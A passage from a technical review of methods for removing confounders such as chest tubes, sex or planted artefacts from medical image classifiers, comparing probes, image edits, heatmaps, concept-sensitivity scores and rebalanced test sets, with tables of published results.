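The sign of the tube feature identifies every tube. A probe that uses this feature alone has a margin of 1, the distance from its boundary to the nearest images. A probe that weights both features equally also identifies every tube, but its margin is 1.41, with all four points at that distance. An SVM maximises the margin, so it uses the disease feature even though the tube feature is sufficient. Under mild conditions, an unpenalised logistic regression approaches the same solution if training continues long enough.

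For this to happen, the disease only has to predict the tube well among the images nearest to the tube-only probe's boundary, not across all images. In the example, the disease and tube labels are unrelated overall if each of the four points holds the same number of images.

Projecting out the probe's weights would then damage a classifier that had no shortcut. In the example, one round of INLP moves both the image of a treated pneumothorax and the image with neither tube nor disease to $(0, 0)$. A head that used only the disease feature could tell the two images apart before the projection but not after.

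This undermines amnesic probing, a test in which researchers remove a concept with INLP and, if the main classifier gets worse, conclude that it was using the concept. The head in the example gets worse even though it never used the tube. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in experiments, mostly on text. When they applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept, the classifiers either started to use it or became less accurate. As the correlation between the concept and the main task rose, INLP removed more of the task's features, until the classifier was guessing at random.

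Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the final classifier, and propose a score for how much it relies on the concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* supports this recommendation because it found accuracy gains with little change in what probes recovered.

### Disease probes at different depths

Probes can also predict the disease, and the confounder is then used only to group the results. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 linear pneumothorax probes to successive stages of MedCLIP's frozen image encoder. They measured how far each probe's predicted probabilities were from 0.5 and compared this distance between images with and without drains. They did not try to remove information about the drain from the features.

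Average confidence was low and stable across the first 13 of the encoder's 16 blocks, then diverged between the groups of images. At the end, it was between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with pneumothorax and below 0.25 for those without. Among the images without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a shortcut that depends on a small, localised object, because artificial shortcuts of that kind also emerged late in earlier experiments. If so, a correction at an early layer would come before the drain has much influence on the prediction.

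The evidence for a shortcut is fairly weak, however. Distance from 0.5 doesn't show whether a drain pushed the probability of pneumothorax up or down. The comparison is also between different patients, and it relies on the unreliable drain labels for images without pneumothorax.

### Combining many detectors

Each type of probe can miss something, so another option is to run many detectors and count how many flag a problem. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) provides a software toolkit with more than 20 detectors, including linear and nonlinear probes, clustering methods and comparisons of error rates between groups. The toolkit also includes six methods for reducing shortcuts and can run the same detectors before and after a correction.

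Cajas and colleagues tested 13 of the detectors on chest X-ray features. On CheXpert, probes flagged sex for six of seven encoders but never flagged race. Several other detectors flagged race, and Cajas and colleagues suggest that encoders represent it in a more scattered or nonlinear way that linear probes can't find.

A shortage of data may be a simpler explanation. In the 2023 orthogonalisation study, linear probes distinguished White patients from others with AUROCs of up to 0.848 on MIMIC and 0.780 on CheXpert. Those probes were trained on 181,342 and 76,205 images respectively, whereas Cajas and colleagues had only about 1,300 MIMIC images with race labels and 2,000 CheXpert images. The comparison isn't exact because the encoders were mostly different. But Cajas and colleagues' simulations also show that a probe can miss a weak signal. With 1,000 artificial samples, the probe always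 detected a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in the affected features but never one of 0.2 standard deviations.

Detectors can also agree on a difference that does not exist. On artificial data with no difference between the groups, three of the detectors raised an alarm every time. On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, but without those three, only three to five of the remaining ten did. In the simulations, requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but also missed the shift of 0.2.

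Cajas and colleagues also ran the probes among patients with the same diagnosis, which is loosely similar to computing the conditional AUROC. The probes detected sex among CheXpert patients with pleural effusion, for example, so differences in diagnosis can't fully explain the signal. They caution that finding such information does not show that a classifier relies on it or that anyone is harmed.

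The following table assumes that the developer wants to know whether a projection has removed a chest tube from a pneumothorax classifier's features.

| Probe design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the images used to fit LEACE | That the code works as intended | Anything about new patients or nonlinear traces |
| Regression of linear disease scores on the confounder, after orthogonalising the same images | That the calculation is correct | Whether the correction removed the confounder |
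| Linear probe on new patients | Whether that probe can still find the tube | Whether a nonlinear probe could find it, or whether the signal comes from the disease |
| Neural network on new patients | Whether nonlinear traces remain, if it succeeds | That no traces remain, if it fails |
| Comparison with the imputation ceiling | Conditional leakage, if the probe is clearly above the ceiling | That there is no leakage, if the probe is below it |
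| Neural network within diagnosis groups | Whether the features reveal more than the diagnosis | Whether the signal is the tube or the severity of the disease |
| Correction applied to shuffled features | That the correction itself adds information, if prediction beats chance | That the correction is safe, if prediction stays at chance |
| Drop in disease AUROC after INLP | How much the projection hurts that head | Whether the original classifier used the tube |
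| Disease probes at several layers, sorted by tube status | Where in the network the groups diverge | Whether the tube causes the difference |
| Many detectors combined | Whether different methods agree, after excluding those that always raise an alarm | Whether the classifier uses the tube or does harm |

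## Evidence from images with the artefact added or taken away

Probes test only whether the features encode a chest tube. The most direct way to test whether the classifier's score depends on the tube is to change only the tube. A developer takes an X-ray without a tube, inserts one digitally, and runs both versions through the corrected classifier. The patient, lung and scanner are the same in both versions, so if the edit is realistic, any difference between the two scores comes from the tube.

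### What an edit measures

Let $x$ be an image without the artefact and $x^+$ the same image with it. For a linear head with weights $w$, applied after a projection $P$, the score changes by

$$\Delta(x) = w^\top P\,\bigl(f(x^+) - f(x)\bigr).$$

Adding or removing the tube leaves the score unchanged if the projection removes the resulting change in the features, or if the head does not respond to whatever change remains. A corrected classifier can therefore pass this test even though the tube can still be detected by a probe.

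Anders and colleagues define a model's sensitivity to an artefact as the average size of this change, ignoring its sign. Keeping the sign helps reveal overcorrection. In the earlier worked example, the original head ignored tubes, but after mean projection a tube lowered the score by 0.46. A signed average shows that the correction pushed the score the wrong way. But it can also be close to zero because the tube raises some patients' scores and lowers others', so both averages are worth reporting.

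Most studies of medical images instead compare accuracy on a set of ordinary images with accuracy on an attacked set, which contains the same images with the artefact inserted into all of them, whatever their diagnosis. A classifier that ignores the artefact does equally well on both. AUROC would be a poor substitute for accuracy here because it depends only on how the scores rank the images. If a tube adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, however heavily the classifier relies on tubes. To detect that reliance with AUROC, the developer could insert tubes only into the images without pneumothorax.

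Adding an artefact is usually easier than removing one. Anders and colleagues give the example of an opaque watermark, which destroys the information in the pixels beneath it, so anyone removing it has to guess what was there.

### Comparing the estimated direction with the edit

Edited pairs can also show whether a projection removes the right direction. The difference $f(x^+) - f(x)$ is the change the artefact makes to the features of one image, and the developer can compare it with the estimated confounder direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

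Pahde and colleagues made this comparison for the pattern-based directions described earlier. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions from ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images with eight diagnoses, and brightened X-rays of children's hands from a dataset for estimating bone age. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based direction was closer than the weights of an SVM to the true change. The SVM weights better separated images with the artefact from those without it, as the theory predicts.

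Bareeva and colleagues studied three artefacts that occur naturally in ISIC 2019: sticking plasters, which appear with ordinary moles; ink from skin markers, which appears with moles and benign keratoses (harmless growths); and light reflections, which appear with benign keratoses. They estimated each artefact's direction twice, once from ordinary images with and without the artefact and once from 1,000 pairs made by cutting artefacts out of some images and pasting them onto others.

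For reflections in a ResNet18 network, the average cosine similarities with the true change were:

| Images used for the estimate | Pattern-based direction | Classifier-based direction |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary images | 0.469 | 0.328 |

Pairs of the same image with and without the artefact don't mix the artefact with the diagnosis. In the additive example with tubes and pneumothorax, ordinary images give the direction $t + 0.77e$, whereas edited pairs give $t$ alone.

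Even with a cosine similarity of 0.617, projection leaves much of the artefact in place. If an image's change has that similarity with the direction, projection removes 38% of the change's squared length ($0.617^2 = 0.38$). At 0.328, it would remove 11%. A better estimate of the direction might not help much, since the pattern-based direction from pairs is already the average of the individual changes. A reflection seems to shift different images in different directions, and projecting out a single direction cannot remove all of these shifts. Whether the remainder affects the prediction depends on the classifier's head.

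The results varied widely between networks. For reflections in VGG16, pattern-based directions scored 0.919 with pairs and 0.885 with ordinary images. In EfficientNet-B0, those from ordinary images scored −0.077 for plasters and −0.012 for skin markers, so they were almost unrelated to the artefacts. Using pairs raised these scores to 0.454 and 0.440. One likely reason for the low plaster score with ordinary images is that the images with plasters were all of moles, while the images without them covered every diagnosis. A developer with only ordinary images would have had no warning of the problem, because an SVM could still recognise plasters from the same network's features with 95.9% accuracy.

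A more accurate direction doesn't guarantee a better correction. Pahde and colleagues tested this with RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the network so that its output becomes less sensitive to changes along the direction. The method depends on the same estimate of the direction as projection does. On skin images with a timestamp added to each, a ResNet18's accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the pattern-based direction and to 0.59 with the SVM's. On clean images, however, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern-based direction and to 0.82 with the SVM's. On brightened hand X-rays, the SVM's direction gave higher accuracy, 0.73 against 0.67 for the pattern-based one. On images with pasted plasters, accuracy was 0.79 before and after every version of the correction. The plasters had lowered accuracy by only five percentage points, so there was little to correct.

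### What else lies along the direction

P-ClArC assumes that clean images hardly vary along the artefact's direction. Bareeva and colleagues checked this by measuring the positions of 500 clean images along each direction in ResNet18.

Clean images showing pale skin or white patches lay far along the reflection direction, and both could matter for the diagnosis. The artefact directions were also not at right angles to the directions of the average features for each diagnosis. Projecting out the reflections would therefore change the features of images without reflections.

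Projection can badly reduce accuracy on images without the artefact, as an experiment with computer-generated birds showed. The researchers planted a green box in the training images so that a network would assign any bird next to a box to the second of two species. Birds of that species without a box then also lay far along the box's direction, apparently because the network represented the box and the species in similar ways. P-ClArC raised ResNet18's accuracy on birds with a box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered it on birds without one from 98.8% to 40.1%, a drop that testing only on images with a box would have missed.

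Removing many artefacts at once was even more harmful. In another set of bird images, with ten species and ten background objects linked to one of them, removing all ten directions lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean birds from 93.3% to 3.6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. In EfficientNet-B0, the cosine similarity between an object's direction and a species' average features reached 0.90.

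This kind of damage may be worst where a shortcut is strongest. A network that uses an artefact to predict a diagnosis can be more efficient if it represents the two together. If it does, projection cannot remove one without the other.

### Projecting only when needed

Bareeva and colleagues try to avoid this damage with a reactive version of P-ClArC, in which the projection depends on the predicted class, a linear artefact detector, or both. The table gives percentage accuracy on ISIC 2019, first for clean images and then for test images with a reflection superimposed.

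| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| P-ClArC on every image | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Reactive, by predicted class | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Reactive, by detected artefact | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Reactive, both conditions | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

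The uncorrected networks clearly reacted to the reflections. P-ClArC helped only VGG16 on the edited images, and it lowered all three networks' scores on clean images by at least 15 percentage points.

After P-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0 had almost the same accuracy on clean and edited images, apparently because it gave every image the same diagnosis, whether or not the image had been edited. Its F1 score, which combines the share of each diagnosis's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that diagnosis that are correct, fell from 82.0 to 8.5 on clean images. A classifier that gave every image the most common of the eight diagnoses would also have an average F1 score of 8.5, with an accuracy of about 51.5%. The similar accuracies are therefore not good evidence that the network had learned to ignore reflections.

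The reactive versions preserved most of the accuracy on clean images but recovered less on edited ones, especially in VGG16. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to conditions that don't always trigger when they should. The reflection detectors were 92% to 98% accurate on held-out images, but the reflections in those images were natural. The network may represent a superimposed reflection differently, so the detector may miss it.

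Test images with natural artefacts would not have revealed the shortcut, because ResNet18 classified 80.4% of them correctly both before and after correction with P-ClArC. Relying on a plaster helps the model classify a benign mole correctly, and does harm only when the plaster is next to a melanoma.

### Skin, gut, chest and heart

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compared projection with fine-tuning on four types of medical data. They planted one artefact in each training set, always in a single class:

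- a black circle, like the view through a microscope, in 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019;
- a timestamp in 10% of the images showing disease in HyperKvasir, a collection of 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract;
- increased brightness in 10% of the images showing cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in a subset of 28,878 CheXpert X-rays;
- a constant signal in the first second of one lead for 50% of the recordings showing left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened heart muscle) in PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 electrocardiograms (ECGs).

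Inserting the artefact into every test image or recording exposed large shortcuts. A vision transformer (ViT, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) wrongly flagged 12% of X-rays with normal hearts before brightening and 97% after.

The study compared four corrections: Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), RR-ClArC, P-ClArC and reactive P-ClArC. RRR fine-tunes the network with a penalty for relying on pixels inside a mask that marks the artefact. It doesn't apply to brightness, which has no definite location to mask. Each cell gives accuracy on the clean test set, then on the attacked one.

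| Data | Correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | None | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.27 |
| | RRR | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| | RR-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.31 |
| | P-ClArC | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.30 |
| | Reactive P-ClArC | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.30 |
| Gut | None | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
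| | RRR | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.54 |
| | RR-ClArC | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| | P-ClArC | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.43 |
| | Reactive P-ClArC | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Chest X-ray | None | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| | RR-ClArC | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.31 |
| | P-ClArC | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
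| | Reactive P-ClArC | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.32 |

In VGG16 and ResNet50, projection removed much of the dependence on the artefact. Reactive P-ClArC matched P-ClArC on the attacked images with almost no loss on the clean ones. It did better than in the 2024 experiments, perhaps because the planted artefacts were easy to detect. Fine-tuning usually did better still. According to the study, this is because projection only removes information, whereas fine-tuning lets the network learn other ways to make the diagnosis. However, fine-tuning involves the retraining that projection avoids.

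In five of the six comparisons for VGG16 and ResNet50, P-ClArC left the network less accurate on clean images than on attacked ones. P-ClArC gives the clean and attacked versions of an image the same position along the removed direction, so if the predictions still differ, the artefact must be affecting them through other directions.

The projection hardly helped the transformer, even though an SVM recognised brightened X-rays from the transformer's last layer with an AUROC of 1.0. A direction that detects an artefact almost perfectly can still miss most of the artefact's effect on the prediction. Only RRR, which works on pixels, helped much, raising accuracy on the attacked skin images from 0.27 to 0.59.

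The ECG results show that accuracy can stay high when a network relies on a shortcut. The constant signal lowered the uncorrected network's accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, because this was an average over 23 conditions. But the share of recordings wrongly flagged for a thickened heart muscle rose from 0% to 43%. P-ClArC lowered this to 2%, RR-ClArC to 9% and RRR to 32%.

All the artefacts in these removal experiments were added deliberately. The study used natural artefacts, such as pacemakers, rulers and insertion tubes, only to test detection and localisation. The X-ray result therefore concerns a uniform change in brightness, which is much simpler than a chest tube. The clean test sets were not entirely clean, because some of the images that the network ranked highest for the black circle or the timestamp already contained similar artefacts.

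### Heatmaps

Adding or removing the artefact shows how much the prediction changes, and a heatmap shows which pixels contributed to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a heatmap by passing the network's output backwards layer by layer. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. Researchers use these shares to calculate artefact relevance, the proportion that falls inside a mask of the artefact.

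A heatmap needs no edited image, so it can reveal a shortcut in a single real X-ray. It can also show that a corrected network still relies on the wrong part of the image. But low artefact relevance is not a reliable sign of a good correction. On the gut images, P-ClArC reduced ResNet50's artefact relevance from 0.51 to 0.18 and RR-ClArC only reduced it to 0.34, yet RR-ClArC was more accurate on the attacked images. On ECGs, RRR reduced false alarms even though it raised artefact relevance from 0.48 to 0.57.

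Artefact relevance is hard to interpret partly because it has no natural zero. If relevance were spread evenly over the image, artefact relevance would equal the mask's share of the image's area, which is large for a circle around the whole lesion. The mask may also not match what the network detects. Pahde and colleagues found that their networks responded only to the border of the black circle, not the whole dark area. An artefact such as a change in brightness has no mask. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that someone can manipulate a network to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions.

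### Concept sensitivity

Concept-sensitivity scores need neither masks nor edited images. They measure how fast the network's output changes when its features move slightly along the confounder direction $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla_h s(h)^\top v, \qquad h = f(x).$$

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures the share of images with the artefact for which $S(x)$ is positive. A share of 0.5 is supposed to mean that the artefact has no influence, so studies often report the distance from 0.5. But that distance is also zero when the artefact strongly raises the score for half of the images and strongly lowers it for the other half.

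The TCAV score can be misleading if the direction is wrong. In the earlier tube example, a tube shifts the features by $(1, 0)$, but the weights of the best linear probe point along $(1, -0.5)$. A head with weights $(0, 1)$ ignores the tube, but its sensitivity along the probe's weights is −0.5, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that tubes lower the head's output. Pattern-based directions avoid this error but can cause another. If the direction is estimated from ordinary images and is $t + 0.77e$, a head that uses only the disease will appear to use the tube.

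In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues tested TCAV on networks that had to rely on a known concept. They generated ten classes of birds, each defined by a single body part, and chose all other parts at random. The scores showed the greatest possible dependence on the defining part in all three networks (ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0) when the directions were pattern-based. Scores from classifier-based directions reached that maximum only in ResNet18 and understated the dependence in the other two.

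Sensitivity scores are least informative after RR-ClArC, because the method's training penalty is the square of the same quantity:

$$L = \left(\nabla_h s(h)^\top v\right)^2.$$

A score of zero then shows that the training worked as intended, much as an AUROC of 0.5 for a linear probe does after LEACE. In the 2025 comparison, RR-ClArC reduced the transformer's average sensitivity to 0.00 on all three image datasets. The transformer's accuracy on the attacked images rose only from 0.27 to 0.31 for skin and from 0.25 to 0.31 for chest X-rays, and stayed at 0.42 for the gut.

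The opposite happened on ECGs, where P-ClArC nearly eliminated the false alarms but the TCAV score's distance from 0.5 rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10. When a sensitivity score and a well-made edit give conflicting results, the edit is better evidence, because it changes the input itself and its result includes effects outside the estimated direction.

### When the edit misleads

A network's accuracy may drop on an edited image simply because the image is unlike anything in its training data. Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the training examples of one handwritten digit, trained a network to recognise all the digits, and then coloured every test image. They tried this with each of the ten digits, and accuracy fell below 30% for five of them, compared with 98% to 99% on ordinary images. In most of these cases, the network misclassified coloured digits as the one that had been coloured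 in training, as expected if it used colour as a shortcut. Accuracy also fell when that digit was a 2, but the errors didn't concentrate on the 2, so the colour had disrupted classification without acting as a shortcut. Checking which wrong answers become more common helps to distinguish these two effects.

Editing an image can also change more than the artefact. The green box in the bird images sometimes covered the beak, so the change in the features also reflected the missing beak. Bareeva and colleagues used many pairs to reduce this effect, but averaging only helps if the box hides different things in different images. Chest tubes usually enter through the side of the chest, so a pasted tube would tend to cover similar parts of the lung across images, and averaging would help less.

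How researchers cut out an artefact also matters. For the skin images, Bareeva and colleagues used heatmaps from a VGG16 network to decide which pixels belonged to a reflection or a plaster, and discarded the heatmaps that looked wrong. If a heatmap also highlighted some of the surrounding skin, the edit copied that skin into the new image.

The more dangerous error for a hospital is to conclude that the correction worked when it didn't. If a pasted tube looks so artificial that the network doesn't detect it as a tube, the score will stay the same even though the network still uses the shortcut. A developer can check for this by running the same edited images through the uncorrected classifier. If its score doesn't change either, the test can't show whether the correction worked. A probe trained on real tubes should also detect the pasted ones. The developer could also paste in an object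 of similar size and contrast that has no association with the disease, to measure how much any foreign object changes the score.

### Confounders that cannot be pasted in

A patient's sex or the make of a scanner affects the whole image, so cutting and pasting can't change it. Generative models may help, because they can produce a counterfactual image, which shows how the same X-ray might look if one property were different. The pacemaker labels in the 2025 comparison came from Weng and colleagues' work on counterfactuals made with diffusion models, which are networks that learn to turn noise into images in many small steps. To remove a pacemaker from an X-ray, such a model can add some noise to the image and then remove the noise while steering towards a version without the pacemaker. It fills in plausible anatomy where the pacemaker was, so it can take artefacts away as well as add them.

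The generator learns from an archive that may contain the same association as the classifier's training data. In CANDID-PTX, most images with a chest tube also show a pneumothorax, so a generator trained on it could add a pneumothorax as well when used only to add a tube. In the earlier worked example, a pneumothorax adds 2 to the original head's score and a tube adds nothing. If the generator added a pneumothorax along with the tube in one in ten images, the average score would rise by 0.2, and the classifier would appear to use the tube as a shortcut when it doesn't.

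Such an error could also cause overcorrection, because a developer who adjusted the projection until the generated pairs received equal scores would remove part of the classifier's response to the collapsed lung. Radiologists could compare the two versions of each image and reject pairs in which the lung had changed. If the confounder has a definite location, the developer could also keep the original pixels everywhere else. Neither method works well for a scanner's effect on the whole image, because nobody knows exactly what the same patient's X-ray would have looked like on the other scanner.

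## Evidence from test data in which the correlation is changed

Developers can choose which patients to test a classifier on, even though they can't change the patient's sex or the scanner in an existing X-ray. They usually train the classifier on data in which the confounder and the disease mostly occur together, then test it on images in which the two are unrelated or their association is reversed. All the test images can be real, so the result doesn't depend on how realistic an edit is.

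### Four groups and three test sets

In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) drew a training set from CheXpert in which most men had a pleural effusion and most women did not. The last column of the table shows how a rule that flags every man and no woman would perform on these images.

| Group | Training images | Correct under the rule |
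|---|---|---|
| Women without effusion | 10,400 | 100% |
| Men with effusion | 10,400 | 100% |
| Women with effusion | 546 | 0% |
| Men without effusion | 546 | 0% |
| All | 21,892 | 95% |

A rule that predicts effusion from sex alone, with no information about the lungs, has an average accuracy of 95% because the two groups it gets wrong make up only 5% of the images. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four combinations of sex and effusion, is 0%. Its average accuracy also drops when the mix of groups changes. It falls to 50% on a balanced test set, where sex and effusion are unrelated, and to 5% on a reversed one, where 95% of the images come from the two rare groups.

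AUROC depends on the mix in the same way. In the training mix, about 90% of the pairs that AUROC compares are a man with an effusion and a woman without one. In the reversed set, about 90% are a woman with an effusion and a man without one.

Müller and colleagues trained a network on these images without any precaution against shortcuts. Its AUROC for effusion was 0.985 on held-out images with the same correlation, 0.805 on balanced images and 0.458 on reversed ones. A second network, trained to keep sex and disease separate, scored 0.938, 0.924 and 0.877 on the same three sets. A developer who tested only on held-out images from the same source would have chosen the first network, which performs much worse when the correlation changes.

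Worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of four noisy numbers. In artificial data without any correlation, Holstege and colleagues measured an average accuracy of about 83.7% in every group, but the worst-group accuracy averaged 82.0%. The problem grows as groups shrink. If a test set from CANDID-PTX had 34 images of a tube without pneumothorax, the accuracy in that group would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

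### Projection on birds and faces

The most detailed results for projection are on ordinary photographs and come from the 2024 paper that introduced JSE. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the confounder is whether the background is water or land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the confounder is the person's sex.

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50, pretrained on other images, on data with a chosen correlation between two labels. They reduced its features to 300 dimensions, fitted each removal method on them, and retrained a linear head on the same biased data. The two labels were uncorrelated in the test sets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The column headings give the share of training images in which the two labels matched, for example the share of images with a water background that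 show waterbirds.

| Method | Waterbirds, 50% | 70% | 90% | CelebA, 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.3 | 83.6 | 72.4 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| INLP | 87.4 | 85.2 | 71.8 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| RLACE | 87.5 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| LEACE | 87.6 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 82.5 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
| JSE | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 74.4 |

Without a correlation, there was no shortcut to remove, and all the methods did about equally well. At a 90% correlation, LEACE and RLACE did worse on Waterbirds than no removal. On CelebA, they raised worst-group accuracy by a few points but lowered average accuracy from 78.9% to about 73.4%. Only JSE clearly helped on both datasets.

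JSE did not have this advantage on text. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the confounder was two exclamation marks. Worst-group accuracy at 90% was 49.7% without removal, 63.4% with JSE and 67.6% with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the language model's features for the two labels overlap. JSE searches for directions at right angles, so one would expect it to perform worse when the features overlap.

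### Retraining the head on the same biased data

The accuracies in the individual groups show what went wrong with LEACE. These are the results for Waterbirds at 90%, again in percent.

| Method | Landbird on land (common) | Waterbird on water (common) | Landbird on water (rare) | Waterbird on land (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 98.4 | 92.0 | 77.5 | 72.9 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 92.7 |
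| RLACE | 57.4 | 75.5 | 92.9 | 96.1 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 78.6 | 91.1 | 95.4 |
| JSE | 91.9 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |

The uncorrected network was weakest on the combinations that were rare in training, as expected if it relied on a shortcut. After INLP, RLACE or LEACE, the networks were instead weakest on the combinations they had seen most often. A heatmap in the paper shows the network, after INLP, mistaking a waterbird for a landbird because of the water around it.

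The earlier result about tubes and pneumothorax predicts this reversal. If the two effects on the features add up, a confounder cancels a share $\beta$ of the task's effect after any projection that achieves linear guardedness. $\beta$ is the proportion of waterbirds on water backgrounds minus the proportion on land backgrounds, $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If a waterbird scores $d$ higher than a landbird on the same background, a water background lowers the score by $0.8d$, so a waterbird on water scores only $0.2d$ above a landbird on land.

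A threshold midway between these two common groups is at a distance of

$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,d}{2} = 0.1\,d$$

from each of them, and at a distance of

$$\frac{(1+\beta)\,d}{2} = 0.9\,d$$

from each of the rare groups. The common groups lie so close to the threshold that the classifier often gets them wrong. The real differences between groups were smaller than this simple model implies, but they had the predicted sign for both LEACE and RLACE on both datasets.

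Retraining the head can't fix this, because the ratio between the two effects is the same for every linear head, even one trained on balanced data. To change the ratio, the developer would have to fit the projection differently, for example on a balanced sample (where $\beta$ is zero) or within label groups, as task-conditional LEACE does.

A stronger correlation also changed what the ResNet50 learned, so the projection may not account for all of the decline. Holstege and colleagues ran the same test on artificial features that did not depend on any network's training, and the results show that the projection alone can cause most of the decline. As the correlation between the task's feature and the confounder's feature rose from 0 to 0.9, worst-group accuracy fell from 81.9% to 68.4% without removal, from 81.8% to 51.0% with LEACE and from 82.0% to 80.3% with JSE.

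### How a reversed test set rewards overcorrection

Many studies report only the average accuracy on each test set. The accuracies in the four Waterbirds groups can be used to calculate what this average would have been on test sets with equal numbers of both kinds of bird and with 90%, 50% or 10% of the images from the common groups.

| Method | Training mix | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
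| No removal | 93.2 | 85.2 | 77.2 |
| INLP | 77.3 | 83.5 | 89.7 |
| RLACE | 69.3 | 80.5 | 91.7 |
| LEACE | 72.2 | 81.6 | 90.9 |
| JSE | 90.2 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Ranked by accuracy on the reversed set, RLACE and LEACE would come first, although they have the lowest worst-group accuracies. A reversed test set lowers the accuracy of a classifier that uses the original shortcut, but it also raises the accuracy of one that has learned the opposite shortcut. JSE's accuracy hardly changes across the three columns, which is better evidence of a good correction than a high score in the last column.

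The chest tube results show the same pattern. On CANDID-PTX, LEACE made it much harder to distinguish the two common groups, treated pneumothoraces and images with neither tube nor disease. The loss would not have appeared on a test set of only untreated pneumothoraces and healthy patients with tubes.

### Rebalancing instead of projecting

A developer who has labels for both the confounder and the disease could retrain the head with all four groups equally represented, without changing the features. Holstege and colleagues tried this on the same networks. With 90% matching labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.6% with rebalancing and 87.8% with JSE. On CelebA, it was 77.9% and 74.4%, respectively. With 95% matching labels, rebalancing was more accurate by about three percentage points on Waterbirds and five on CelebA.

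JSE may have done worse at 95% because the two labels differed in so few training images, and those images are needed to distinguish the confounder's direction from the task's. In simulations, JSE did worse when the correlation was strong and the sample was small. INLP did worse as the sample grew, because with more data it more reliably detected that the task's feature also predicted the confounder, and removed that feature.

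Projection has an advantage when few images are labelled for the confounder. Rebalancing can use only images whose group is known, whereas JSE can estimate a direction from a small labelled sample and then train the head on all the images. With 500 labelled images, JSE had a higher average worst-group accuracy than rebalancing on both datasets, although the results varied a lot between runs. Similarly, a hospital might have thousands of X-rays with diagnoses but have checked only a few hundred of them for tubes.

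### SPLINCE and a lightly retrained head

In 2025, Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on text. Unlike JSE, SPLINCE achieves linear guardedness. One task was to recognise professors' biographies, with gender as the confounder. The other was to recognise toxic comments, with language (English, German or French) as the confounder. The test sets again had no correlation between the label and the confounder. After each projection, the researchers retrained a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, because without the penalty SPLINCE and LEACE would give identical predictions.

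As the correlation in the training data became stronger, SPLINCE began to achieve higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and mean projection. This is probably because LEACE shrinks the task's signal when the two labels are closely associated. A head then needs large weights to use what is left, and the penalty discourages them. SPLINCE keeps the signal at its original size. But the ratio between the confounder's effect and the task's effect is the same for both methods, so SPLINCE should not prevent the reversal seen in the bird data.

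An experiment with a fixed head shows signs of this reversal. The researchers applied the projections to the last layer of three Llama language models and measured how strongly a profession's gender stereotype affected the odds that the model would continue a sentence with "he" instead of "she". They also measured the effect of factual information about gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". A value of 1 means no effect.

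| Model | Effect | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual gender | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
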